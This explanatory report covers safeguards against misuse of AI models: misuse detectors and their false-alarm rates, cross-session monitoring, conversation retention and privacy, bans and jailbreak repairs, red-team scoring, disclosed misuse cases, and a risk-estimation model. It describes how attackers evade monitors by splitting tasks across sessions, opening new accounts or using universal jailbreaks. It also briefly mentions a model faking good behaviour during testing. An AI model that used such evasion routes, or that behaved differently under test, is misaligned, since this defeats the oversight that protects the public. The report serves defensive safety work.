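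The probe flagged 5.44% of harmless conversations in the main test set, but only 18 of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions (0.56%). The main test set contained much more material close to the boundary between attack and defence, so 5.44% is a better guide for security professionals and 0.56% for most programmers. Even at 0.56%, a million harmless sessions would produce 5,600 false alarms. If there were also 20 malicious sessions and the probe caught them all, about one flag in 280 would be correct.

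A stricter threshold cut the false alarms on coding sessions to 3, or 0.09%, but it also lowered recall from 78.7% to 67.6% on a separate set of 1,000 harmful requests. Language models reading whole coding sessions raised at most 3 false alarms even at the looser setting, though their procedure differed too much for a direct comparison. These results support pairing a probe with a slower text classifier, as Anthropic does.

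The probe reduced Beam's output by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users when it ran on its own graphics processor. When the probe shared one with the model, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

### Detection across sessions

A monitor that covers only one session has no record of earlier ones. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, argue that attackers can exploit this because they keep everything they obtained in earlier sessions, so no single session has to contain enough to look harmful.

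One study tested nine models on the same harmful tasks, presented in a single message, over several messages in one session, and across separate sessions. An attempt counted as successful if it produced at least half of what the task required. The average success rate was 18.7% for a single message, 26% for one session and 37.4% across sessions. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, were not meaningfully easier to misuse across sessions. The study covered only two kinds of harmful task, so it shows that splitting a task across sessions can make misuse easier, but not how common this weakness is.

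Their detector, Magnet, keeps an inventory for each user. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. After every session, a language model reads the answers and records a 1 for each component they supplied and a 0 for the rest. Magnet combines the sessions with a logical OR, so a component that has a 1 in any session keeps it:

session A: 1 0 0 0 0

session B: 0 0 0 0 0

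session C: 1 0 0 1 0

inventory: 1 0 0 1 0

This user has two of the five components. If the threshold is 60%, a third will raise a flag, but asking again for one they already have will have no effect.

Magnet ignores what the user says the material is for. Isak and Dressman argue that users can easily give a false reason but have a harder time disguising what a model produced. They prefer an inventory to a running summary because nobody can know in advance which harmless-looking item will matter later, and a summary may leave it out. However, a professional who collects the same components for legitimate work gets the same inventory as an attacker, so they suggest treating stated intent as a separate signal that developers can combine with the inventory.

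An evaluation of Magnet compared it with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. A detector that judged each session separately was correct in 96.2% of its flags (its precision) but caught only 44.6% of the misuse (its recall). A second detector, which kept the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history, had a recall of 72.0%. Magnet's recall was 75.0%, and its other published scores imply a precision of about 95%. Most of the improvement in recall therefore came from looking across sessions, and Magnet's design added three percentage points.

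The inventory's advantage was clearer in a stress test meant to overload the detectors. Recall fell from 59% to 43% for the detector that kept 20 messages, and from 73% to 66% for Magnet. The paper also claims that adding harmless sessions weakens the 20-message detector, but in its own experiment this made little difference to any of the three detectors.

Precision would fall far below 95% in real use, because misuse made up a much larger share of the test than it does of a real service's traffic. If half the test scenarios were attacks, Magnet's false-positive rate was about 3.6%. Among a million users, 20 of them attackers, it would then flag 15 attackers and roughly 36,000 innocent people, so about one flag in 2,400 would be correct. The false-positive rate in real use might be lower, since some of the harmless test scenarios were failed attacks, which are harder to distinguish from successful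 attacks than ordinary conversations are.

Magnet can find only attacks whose components an expert has already listed. It also assumes that an attacker uses a single account. Isak and Dressman suggest that developers could link accounts through payment details, device characteristics or internet addresses, though each of these methods requires collecting or comparing more personal data.

### Privacy and stored conversations

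Anthropic and OpenAI agree that some serious misuse becomes visible only across several interactions. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that checking each interaction and immediately discarding it is not enough, because the most sophisticated misuse can extend over many sessions and accounts. Interactions have to be stored long enough to compare them. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping conversations for 30 days, including those of business customers who had previously paid for a service that stored nothing. Axios reports that Anthropic expected this to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, but considered it essential.

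Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends the 30-day retention rule to Fable 5.2. The company automatically deletes conversations after that period unless it is conducting a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. If a patient attacker takes eight steps a week apart, any 30-day period will contain at most five of them. Keeping conversations longer would make more such attacks detectable, but it would also leave every other user's conversations exposed for longer.

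The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, argues that people will stop asking chatbots about abortion, protests and abusive relationships if they fear their stored conversations will be exposed. It also expects police and private litigants to seek whatever records companies keep. They may demand a search of everyone's records, for example to find all users who typed a particular phrase. EFF wants companies to insist on a warrant and to minimise the data that law enforcement can reach, but it does not say how companies that do this should detect misuse that takes weeks.

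In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) points out that a single stored conversation can be referred to the police, demanded by a government, used as evidence in a lawsuit and exposed in a data breach. Every provider in the study reserves the right to have people read conversations. If someone has reviewed a conversation, providers may keep it for up to three years after the user deletes it. They may keep safety scores for up to seven years.

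Because misuse is rare, reviewing flagged sessions mostly intrudes on the privacy of innocent people. In the example with 20 malicious sessions in a million, reviewers who read every flagged session would read about 1,000 harmless ones. A second automated check reduces that number to about 50, which protects privacy as well as saving time.

One possible compromise is to store conversations without automatically letting the AI company's staff read them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which business customers store their own conversations, or OpenAI stores them in encrypted form and the customer holds the key. Automated monitors search for patterns across interactions. OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of a suspected problem, unless the customer chooses to show them more. Anthropic is introducing a similar option in which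 customers store the data and have their own employees review the flags.

These systems weaken the case for requiring AI companies to hold readable copies of their business customers' conversations. They also make false alarms harder to resolve. OpenAI's staff can't read the flagged conversation, so they have to either act on a signal that may well be wrong or wait for the customer to explain. Under Anthropic's arrangement, the reviewer can read the conversation but works for the customer. This suits cases where a password has been stolen or an employee is dishonest. But if the organisation itself is planning the misuse, the warning goes to the attacker, so Anthropic has to choose carefully which organisations get this option.

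OpenAI also reserves an exception for severe risks. After notifying a business customer in writing, it can withdraw the customer's zero-retention option for particular models, keep content that its classifiers flag and have staff read it. This allows long-term monitoring where there is already reason for suspicion, without storing every customer's conversations in readable form. But an attacker whose individual requests all look harmless may never arouse that suspicion.

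Neither company's compromise covers people who use a chatbot through an ordinary personal subscription. Their privacy depends more on how the company responds to demands for their records. EFF asks companies to fight bulk demands in court, to warn users before handing over their data so the users can object, and to publish how many demands they receive.

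## How developers respond: bans, patches and withdrawn access

A monitor's flag doesn't stop misuse until the developer acts on it. The developer can withhold one reply, withdraw the model from everyone, or do something in between. Weak evidence is enough to justify withholding a reply, which briefly inconveniences one person, but a developer needs a much stronger reason to withdraw a model because that affects every user.

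According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators get leads on suspicious activity from monitors, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. They work out what the user was doing and, if the evidence allows, who the user is. Then they ban the accounts, use what they learned to improve the safeguards, and share relevant findings with governments and others.

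### From blocked replies to withdrawn models

Blocking a reply is the mildest response. It happens automatically, usually within seconds, when a classifier's score crosses a threshold. In the hypothetical system that Clymer and colleagues designed, the classifiers also log every request they block, and the log becomes evidence for stronger measures if the user keeps trying. Blocking doesn't affect answers the user already has, and the user can immediately try again.

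In the same design, repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension. If the user continues, the developer sends a warning and then bans the account. Software can take these steps at once, while a human review may take hours or days. Because most flags are wrong when misuse is rare, suspending every flagged user for a day does far less damage than banning them all. But a suspension also alerts real attackers and gives them a day to look for another way in.

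A ban can't take back what the user has learned or built. Anthropic banned a group in northern Yemen that was using Claude to develop guided weapons, but it has evidence that the group had already built simulation software that runs without Claude. When an attacker is using a stolen access key, closing the account would punish the victim, so the developer has to cancel the key and help the owner replace it. Criminals used one such key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

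For the most serious incidents, Clymer and colleagues propose that a person review the record and report the user to the authorities. The police can search a building or seize materials, even months after the user's last exchange with the model. The developer controls only how quickly it sends the report. It can't undo the report if the user turns out to be innocent, because the police will still have the user's name.

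Repairing the safeguard protects against people the developer has never identified, because the jailbreak stops working for everyone. The developer may learn of a jailbreak from its own output classifiers, from a public post or from someone it pays for reports. Clymer and colleagues assume the developer adds each new jailbreak to the training data for the model and its classifiers, and updates both every 24 hours. Investigations can also lead to repairs. Anthropic used its findings about weapons programmes to improve its safeguards, and recently introduced classifiers for weapons development and powerful explosives.

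Those 24 hours begin only when somebody identifies the problem. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's biological classifiers had not covered contractors' traffic for 11 months. The 133 million chats averaged about 400,000 a day, so repairing the gap in an hour instead of a day would have made almost no difference to the total. Developers therefore need routine checks that their safeguards are running, as well as red teams that look for ways past them.

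The most severe response is to restrict or withdraw the model. The developer in the hypothetical design does this if its estimate of the risk approaches the limit and repairs have not lowered it. It has one month to act after identifying the problem. Clymer and colleagues call this period arbitrary and expect real developers to act as quickly as they can. A month is short enough only if attackers need longer than that to cause harm. They leave unresolved how to handle attacks that take a few days.

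Withdrawing a model stops misuse even by attackers nobody has detected, which a ban cannot do, but it also cuts off every legitimate user. Switching off a hosted model is technically quick, but a company will be reluctant to do it because of one unconfirmed report, so much of the delay may come from making the decision.

### Converting bans into attacker time

Red teams have difficulty measuring how much bans slow attackers. If the developer bans its testers, they spend paid hours getting new accounts instead of searching for weaknesses. The results also become erratic, since one tester may lose an account in the first hour while another who uses similar attacks keeps theirs all week. If the developer leaves every account open, testers can make hundreds of crude attempts that would quickly get a real attacker banned, so the safeguards look weaker than they are.

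Clymer and colleagues avoid this by running two tests. In the main evaluation, testers keep their accounts. When the system would have banned a tester, the developer tells them and adds a fixed amount of time to their score. The added time counts against testers, so they still have a reason to avoid detection.

A separate ban evaluation determines how much time to add. A second red team tries to get past the identity checks and open new accounts, and the developer records how long this takes. Testers can't break the law, so experts estimate how much faster an attacker could do it by illegal means. The developer needs to repeat the test only when it changes its identity checks, and may not need to run it at all if somebody has already studied the same checks.

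The two results combine simply:

adjusted time = time spent evading safeguards + (number of bans × time to regain access)

Suppose a tester gets answers to ten harmful requests in 30 hours, and the system would have banned the tester four times. If regaining access takes six hours after each ban, the adjusted time is 54 hours. If it takes five minutes, the adjusted time is 30 hours and 20 minutes. The monitor performs equally well in both cases, but the bans add little delay in the second because the identity checks are weak.

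The formula simplifies by treating every ban alike. An attacker who has regained access once may do it faster the next time. But if there is an identity check, each new application may arouse more suspicion. Some novices will also give up after a warning, which a fixed number of added hours doesn't reflect.

### Accounting for daily repairs

An ordinary red-team exercise can also underestimate how much repairs help, because testers get through requests much faster than attackers do. Suppose the exercise contains 20 harmful requests and the developer updates its safeguards every night. A tester who finds a universal jailbreak in the morning can use it on all 20 requests by the evening. A real attacker would have to act on each answer and might be able to use only three a day, so the jailbreak may stop working before the fourth request.

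Clymer and colleagues propose running the repair process every 24 hours or after a tester has fulfilled *N* requests, whichever comes first. *N* is the largest number of answers an attacker could benefit from in a day. In their example, experts set *N* at three, so a tester would need seven successive jailbreaks to get all 20 answers. If each takes 40 hours to find, the total is 280 hours, compared with 40 hours if the first jailbreak had kept working. This calculation assumes that every repair succeeds and that each new jailbreak is as hard to find as the first.

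The chosen value of *N* may be too low, because an attacker who expects the jailbreak to stop working could ask all 20 questions immediately and save the answers. A limit of three a day is realistic only if later questions depend on what happens after the earlier ones, for example because the attacker needs help with a step that has just failed. If an attacker could prepare ten questions in advance, two jailbreaks would be enough and the total would fall to 80 hours. A developer that wants a cautious estimate should therefore try several values of *N*.

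If safeguards are so strong that testers find only one jailbreak in the entire exercise, the developer sees its repair process work only once. Clymer and colleagues suggest editing that jailbreak into several versions and giving each to a different tester. The developer then treats each version as a separate hypothetical case. Ten versions would provide ten measurements of how much a tester gets before a repair takes effect. Because all ten come from one original, though, the results may not apply to a different kind of attack.

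Some exercises leave out repairs by keeping the safeguards fixed until the end. This is a fair way to compare filters, but it treats a jailbreak as permanent. It is also a mistake to assume that a repair has worked because the developer has released it. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, could not verify OpenAI's final repairs to GPT-5.5.

### Bug bounties and response drills

Bug bounties help because a developer can repair only the weaknesses it knows about. A bounty that continues after release can also serve as a permanent red-team exercise. Clymer and colleagues point out that for this to work, the bounty must use requests and scoring comparable to those in the developer's own evaluation. Otherwise the developer gets a list of weaknesses but no measure of how much effort attackers need.

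The hypothetical developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls below what a novice might spend. A novice with less than $30,000 could not buy a jailbreak priced at $50,000 but could buy one priced at $500. The developer would buy the $500 jailbreak and add it to the training data, making it useless to other buyers.

Buying jailbreaks from their sellers could work, but a seller can sell the same text many times, so the purchase protects nobody until the developer has fixed the weakness. Regular purchases by a rich company might also encourage people to produce more jailbreaks for sale. Bounties and purchases are most useful when jailbreaks are scarce. Going by FAR.AI's results, a company that offered thousands of dollars for each jailbreak of a model like Grok 4.5 would mostly be paying for variants of weaknesses it could have found itself for about $58 each.

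Clymer and colleagues also recommend response drills before release, to check that the developer can repair its safeguards in the planned time. A drill might begin with an invented report of a universal jailbreak on a Friday evening. Staff would have to confirm it, find someone with the authority to restrict the model, prepare a repair and test the result. If these steps took 6, 30, 24 and 12 hours, the full response would take three days, although preparing the repair took only one. Most of the avoidable delay would come from finding the right person. A red team would not discover this, because it attacks the software and does not test the company's procedures.

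### Five biology cases

In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned the accounts involved in each case and used the findings to improve its safeguards. Anthropic did not claim that any of the researchers intended harm, and it withheld the names of their institutions and countries.

| Case | How Anthropic noticed it | Known duration or extent | Evidence about purpose |
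|---|---|---|---|
| Grant application for virus research | A classifier blocked the request | Behind it was a platform serving dozens of researchers | Apparently civilian researchers, but work planned at a military institute |
| Virus research by one scientist | Not stated | Several weeks, thousands of messages | Credible institution; possible use in recognising natural threats |
| Grant application for work on another group of viruses | Not stated | About an hour for the application; the account was active for days | Stated aim of weakening a virus; a state-associated laboratory |
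| Computer-aided toxin research | Not stated | Not stated | Explicit medical aim; state support |
| Redesign of several toxins | Not stated | Several projects with quarterly reports | Mostly medical aims, but deliberately vague reports |

For only one of the five cases does Anthropic explain what first drew its attention. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application, along with every related exchange. Anthropic investigated further because of the combination of the research and the military institute, and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. A developer that blocked requests without reading its logs would have missed the platform.

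The second case lasted much longer, but the scientist used only Anthropic's weakest class of models, because the classifiers on stronger ones block this kind of work. Anthropic judged that Claude had mostly provided clerical help. In the third case, a much more capable model drafted an entire application in about an hour, and the classifiers did not block it. A review that takes a day would have been too slow to interrupt that work. The quarterly reports suggest that the work in the fifth case went on for months.

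Intent was unclear because the research was dual-use. Scientists may not know the purpose of their own work either. Anthropic gives the example of the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

Outside experts were similarly cautious. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, as saying that nobody could tell from these cases whether or how the research was connected to a state weapons programme. The pathogens were existing public health threats, and armed forces also study diseases to protect their troops. Some of the researchers had concealed where they were, which can be a sign of a secret programme, but Koblentz noted that they may simply have wanted the best available tools for their careers.

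In the toxin cases, Anthropic based its bans on the rule against using Claude from unsupported regions, so it could act without proving what the researchers intended. The bans are therefore not evidence of attempted weapon-making, and a scientist in a permitted country might have been able to continue the same work. Anthropic's classifiers had mostly not intervened in either project because they were designed mainly to keep novices from making known weapons.

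Anthropic concludes that vetted access is the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities. The evidence partly supports this. To judge whether research belonged to a weapons programme, Koblentz would examine the scientist's publications, the institution, its funding and other evidence about the country. A classifier that reads conversations has little of this information, but a vetting process could ask for much of it. Vetting would still have to deal with real scientists at real institutions whose governments have undisclosed purposes.

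### OpenAI's bans of influence operations

OpenAI had clearer evidence of intent when it banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts in October 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a Russian operation built around a supposed think tank and an Iranian one built around invented journalists. Honest publishers rarely need to invent reporters, but the Iranian network used seven false identities and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

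The Russian operators ran their think tank in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. According to OpenAI, as reported in Antoniuk (2026), *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the local employees apparently did not know they were working for a Russian operation. Much of what the think tank published was the employees' own research, with no sign that AI had written it.

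The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). These reports gave OpenAI the operators' own account of the operation, although people writing to a superior have a reason to exaggerate their success. The reports also described an action in May 2026, so the operation was active more than four months before OpenAI announced the bans.

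OpenAI gave information about both operations to the authorities, which was probably important because the bans had limited effect. Closing a ChatGPT account does not remove a published article or close an office in Latin America. The Russian operators mainly lost help with their paperwork, yet OpenAI rated their operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. An operation can therefore be severe even when the AI system contributes only a small part of it, and a ban will remove only that part.

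### Banned users who return

The first of Anthropic's biology cases suggests that a ban may not stop an organised group for long. In May 2026 the company banned every account it had linked to the platform and worked with partners to take down the networks that supplied the platform's access. The operator regained access within days. The virus research continued, and Claude helped edit some of its results. Anthropic says it is still banning accounts as it finds them.

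A ban evaluation would count this as a delay of a few days. That figure is probably typical for well-resourced groups, but it may be much too low for a novice acting alone, who has no customers to satisfy and no staff to rebuild access. In a campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, operators used Claude's answers without permission to train competing models. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 of their accounts, they quickly moved their traffic to a second set.

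Even a short ban gives the developer another chance to detect the user. After Anthropic banned a Russian buyer who was using Claude to obtain goods for government and defence customers, it added monitoring to catch attempts to open new accounts. Unlike the first time, it already knew how the buyer worked.

Users can also move to another company's model. The platform's operator changed its service to send more permissive models the biology requests that Claude would refuse. Gounder notes that Anthropic did not name the competing model or say whether it answered. Without that information, readers cannot tell how much help the safeguards prevented and how much the researchers obtained elsewhere.

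Companies can reduce this problem by sharing what they find. Anthropic gave its findings about the platform to the affected AI companies and to governments. It did the same after discovering a network of more than 20 fraudulent dating apps, which used Claude to hold conversations and other companies' models to write suggested replies and produce images. Over two weeks, at least 25,000 users talked to the apps' invented people. Each AI company's logs covered only its own part of the operation, so Anthropic's findings gave the others information they lacked. Anthropic also sent details to Apple and Google, whose app stores carried the apps.

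Sharing information can spread mistakes too. If one company names a user it wrongly suspects, several others may cut that person off without examining the evidence. Companies could instead share only a description of the method, which protects the user's identity but makes it easier for a real attacker to register elsewhere. When intent is as uncertain as it was in the biology cases, companies have good reason to pass names only to people who can investigate further, and to tell other companies what pattern to look for.

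### Why disclosed cases give no detection rate

In NTI's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, draws encouragement from the fact that Anthropic detected the attempts, disrupted them and improved its safeguards. He concludes that the risks remain manageable because companies, researchers and governments are investing in protection. The cases do establish that people try to use AI for risky purposes and that Anthropic catches some of them. They can't establish that it catches most of them, because that depends on a ratio:

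detection rate = cases detected ÷ all cases, including those nobody detected

Published cases do not provide either number. Companies choose which detections to disclose, and Anthropic chose its most notable ones for the September report. Anthropic separately analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but it included only accounts with enough detail to study the attackers' methods. The total number of cases is even harder to find because it includes attackers who were never detected.

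Comparing one year or company with another doesn't solve this. If Anthropic publishes ten biology cases next year, the reason could be more misuse, better monitoring or a greater willingness to publish. A company that publishes none may have excellent safeguards, or it may not have looked. Gounder points out that no US law required Anthropic to build the classifier that caught the first case or to publish its report. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports growing calls for government safety standards to replace voluntary consultations. Such standards would help with these comparisons if they required companies to measure detection in the same way.

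Anthropic has also searched more systematically, reviewing 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Because the search started from institutions, it could find work that the classifiers had allowed, but not people whose institutions Anthropic didn't recognise.

A developer could estimate its detection rate by having red-teamers behave like attackers on ordinary accounts without telling the monitoring staff. If the staff catch 30 of 50 such accounts, the detection rate for that kind of attack is about 60%. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the red-teamers' behaviour resembles that of real attackers.

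Another way to estimate the detection rate comes from ecology, where researchers estimate the size of an animal population by sampling it twice. Suppose one method finds 40 malicious accounts, and a second, independent method finds 30, including 10 that the first also found. The first method therefore found a third of the accounts on the second list. If it also found a third of all malicious accounts, there are about 120 in total, and the two methods together found 60 of them, or half. If both methods tend to miss the same careful attackers, the true total is higher than 120 and the detection rate is below half.

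### Anthropic's pause on general release

Developers have often kept a single dangerous model from the public. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. This is the most far-reaching step that any developer has announced in response to the risk of misuse. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the aim as ensuring that safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development.

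Anthropic announced the pause alongside a separate six-week delay to its next model. Amodei said the company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Neither measure halts AI development, and Amodei considers such a halt infeasible and undesirable.

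Holding back a model has an advantage over any response after release, because attackers among the public have not yet received any answers from it. The company also has time to test and improve its filters before attackers can try to get past them on the live system.

The pause also delays scientists and programmers who would have used the new models for legitimate work. It applies only to new models, so it doesn't address weaknesses in those Anthropic has already released. Unreleased models can still be stolen, and attackers can still use other companies' models.

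The value of a pause also depends on when it ends. If Anthropic alone decides whether its filters are good enough, commercial pressure could influence that decision, particularly if competitors release similar models during the pause. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to an employee's. They could check whether the filters have improved enough to end the pause, provided the company gives them the test results and lets them publish their conclusions.

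## From test results to an estimate of risk

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to judge the risk of harm using measurements such as how long red-teamers take to find a jailbreak, how long it takes to ban an account and how long it takes to fix a vulnerability. When experts need seven hours to find a jailbreak, whether the safeguards are good enough also depends on how many people would try to cause harm, how long they would persist and how far they would get without AI.

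### Five steps from a requirement to a decision

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) recommends that developers reach this judgement in five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve. If the usage policy forbids cyberattacks, the requirement is that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out with the model.
2. List the safeguards planned for the finished system. The developer can keep commercially sensitive details from some readers.
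3. Document the evidence that they work. This can include red-team results for the whole system or for single parts, tests on existing sets of harmful requests, and automated attacks. Outsiders should either gather the evidence or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks may defeat safeguards that were adequate at release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why. Outside reviewers should see this justification, and the developer can publish a version with sensitive parts removed.

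The first step, from a usage policy to a safeguard requirement, makes a cyberattack the developer's failure as well as the user's breach of the rules.

The fifth step is the hardest because the procedure sets no pass mark. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* raises the question of which measurements to use and which thresholds correspond to a given level of risk. Shah and colleagues identified the same gap in 2025, writing that red-teaming could show how hard it was to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needed more research.

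Clymer and colleagues, three of whom were at the Institute, proposed a way to estimate risk from test results. Some results need no further analysis, for instance when evading the safeguards clearly takes more time than the AI system's help would save. For less obvious cases, they built an "uplift model", which calculates expected harm from the time it takes to evade the safeguards.

### The uplift model

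The calculation covers novices who pursue one particular route to large-scale harm. Somebody who spends more than two weeks on it counts as making an attempt. The inputs are:

- *a*, the expected number of attempts per year
- *D*, the expected damage from each successful attempt, for example in deaths or dollars
- *T*, the time an attacker invests, which varies from person to person
- *p*_none(t), *p*_pre(t) and *p*_post(t), the chances that an attempt lasting time *t* succeeds without the AI system, with an unguarded version of it, and with the guarded version
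- *Q*, the number of harmful requests a novice makes per day when nothing blocks them
- *E*(r), the total time a novice spends evading safeguards to get *r* requests answered

Risk has the same form in all three situations:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f_T(t) dt

Here f_T(t) describes how common each length of attempt is. The integral averages the chance of success over those lengths, and multiplying by *a* and *D* gives expected damage per year. Uplift is the risk with the guarded system minus the risk with no AI system.

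Experts can estimate *p*_none directly and *p*_pre with the help of capability tests. They derive *p*_post from the red team's results:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

An attacker who has had *r* requests answered has made the same progress with either version of the system. Getting those answers takes r/Q days with the unguarded version, and the guarded version adds the time spent on evasion. Safeguards therefore delay attackers without changing what they eventually get, and the delay reduces risk because some attackers run out of time or patience before they finish.

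### A worked example

Suppose novices make ten attempts a year, half of which end on day 50 and half on day 90. At three requests a day, 75 requests take 25 days with an unguarded system. If evading the safeguards adds another 25 days, a user of the guarded system has made only 25 days' worth of progress by day 50. If 150 requests take 50 days and evasion adds 40, the user has made 50 days' worth of progress by day 90.

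All the numbers in this example are invented. With an unguarded system, the chance of success is 2% after 25 days, 5% after 50 and 8% after 90.

| | No AI system | Unguarded system | Guarded system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if the attempt stops on day 50 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| Chance of success if the attempt stops on day 90 | 2% | 8% | 5% |
| Expected successes per year | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

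The bottom row comes from multiplying each chance by five attempts and adding the results. For the guarded system this is 5 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.05 = 0.35. Without safeguards, the AI system would add 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.50 successes a year, or one every two years. With them, it would add 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.20, or one every five years. If each success caused $1 billion of damage, the safeguards would reduce the expected annual damage due to AI from $500 million to $200 million. The developer would then compare $200 million with the limit it had set.

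The published paper's formula for risk without AI contains a misprint, with *p*_pre where the definitions require *p*_none. Taken literally, it gives a risk without AI of 0.65 and an uplift of 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.30, which would mean that releasing the guarded system prevented attacks that would otherwise succeed.

Even the corrected formula can give a negative uplift. If evasion took long enough, *p*_post would fall below *p*_none, because the calculation assumes that novices keep using the AI system no matter how little it helps them. Real attackers could stop using it and work without AI, so a cautious developer would never set *p*_post lower than *p*_none.

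The example uses a single evasion time for everyone, but Clymer and colleagues treat *E*(r) as a range of possible times. Suppose half the attackers who stop on day 50 find a working jailbreak at once and the other half spend all 50 days looking for one. The average evasion time is still 25 days, but the first group has a 5% chance of success and the second has none, so the average chance is 2.5% instead of 2%. A developer that used only the average time would underestimate the risk from lucky attackers.

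### How fast risk rises after a jailbreak

A risk estimate made before release can quickly go out of date if somebody publishes a universal jailbreak. The hypothetical developer that Clymer and colleagues describe has a month to respond, so it needs to know how much risk could rise in that time.

In one simulation, novices begin attempts on random dates, and on a chosen day a universal jailbreak makes all the safeguards useless. Anyone partway through an attempt keeps their progress and continues at the speed of someone facing no safeguards.

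In the worked example, a novice who has reached day 50 when the jailbreak appears has a 2% chance of success, the same as a user facing no safeguards on day 25. After 25 more days without obstruction, the novice reaches a 5% chance on day 75, rather than on day 90 as they would have with the safeguards still working. The simulation repeats this calculation for many attempts, and the researchers average many runs to see how the yearly risk changes.

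With the example settings, risk starts to rise soon after the jailbreak appears but takes three months to cross the limit. It then levels off at a higher value. The rise is gradual because each attempt takes a long time and most attackers have made little progress by the time of the jailbreak. A developer that responds within a month would therefore have two months to spare, even if it could not repair the safeguards and had to restrict access.

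The three-month figure depends on those settings, so another developer would have to run the simulation with its own numbers. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not change how many people make attempts or when they start. A widely publicised jailbreak could well attract people who would not otherwise have tried, and the limit would then be reached sooner.

A one-month response is also too slow when an attacker needs only a few answers. At three requests a day, someone can make 90 requests in a month, more than the 75 that took 50 days with safeguards in place. If the harm required only ten requests, the attacker would have every answer by the fourth day, and restricting access on day 30 would be 26 days too late. Even if a project takes months, the attacker may need the AI system for only a weekend to collect all the answers.

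Some cyberattacks may take equally little time, since an AI agent can carry out many steps without waiting for its user. Against such threats, a developer has to rely much more on blocking the first harmful answer and limiting who can use the system.

### The claims in the safety case

The uplift estimate is one part of a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that risk stays below a stated level. The main claims in the example by Clymer and colleagues are:

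| Claim | Evidence offered |
|---|---|
| The AI system could raise risk above the limit only by helping novices along one known route | Experts' assessment of capability tests |
| The developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month | Written procedures |
| The red-team test does not overstate the safeguards | Experts' assessment of the requests; skilled, well-paid testers with at least a novice's resources |
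| The developer has not overestimated the delay from bans | A separate test, adjusted by experts for illegal methods |
| The uplift model does not underestimate current risk | Experts' assessment of its assumptions and inputs |
| The simulation does not underestimate how fast risk could rise | Experts' assessment of its assumptions |
| Estimated risk a month ahead is below the limit | The results of the calculations |
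| The safeguards will stay in place | Written procedures; no outsider seems both motivated and able to remove them |

A critic who rejects the conclusion has to identify a claim that is false or poorly supported, which makes the disagreement more precise. If the red team was weak, for example, the developer can hire a better one and recalculate. But the argument depends on nearly all of the claims being true. If eight independent claims each have a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all eight are true is only about 66%.

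The red-team claim also requires the AI system to behave in tests as it will in use. Clymer and colleagues reject the possibility that a model might fake good behaviour during testing, partly because the language models they knew of did not seem able to do so reliably. They made that judgement in 2025, so a developer using the argument for a much more capable model would need new evidence.

### Guessed inputs

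The safeguard tests measure only one input to the uplift model, the evasion time. Experts estimate the other inputs, sometimes with the help of capability tests. If they guessed 100 attempts a year instead of ten, every risk in the worked example would be ten times as high. Past attacks offer little guidance because, as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) notes, terrorists have rarely used chemical or biological weapons, and casualties have been limited.

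The success curves are also hard to measure. Researchers can run an uplift trial, in which one group does a task with the AI system and another without it. In a trial that Anthropic reported, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, give or take 13 points. This was 2.53 times the score without AI, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times for stronger safeguards. But the margin of error puts the ratio between 2.0 and 3.0, so the model could have been on either side of the threshold. Anthropic still gave it the stronger safeguards.

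A score of 63% does not mean a 63% chance of success. All of the participants made critical errors, so possibly none of the plans would have worked. Experts still have to judge what a two-day writing exercise implies about a 90-day project. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that the results of such trials depend on the participants, the time allowed and the tasks, and that people often rely on them without knowing where they stop applying.

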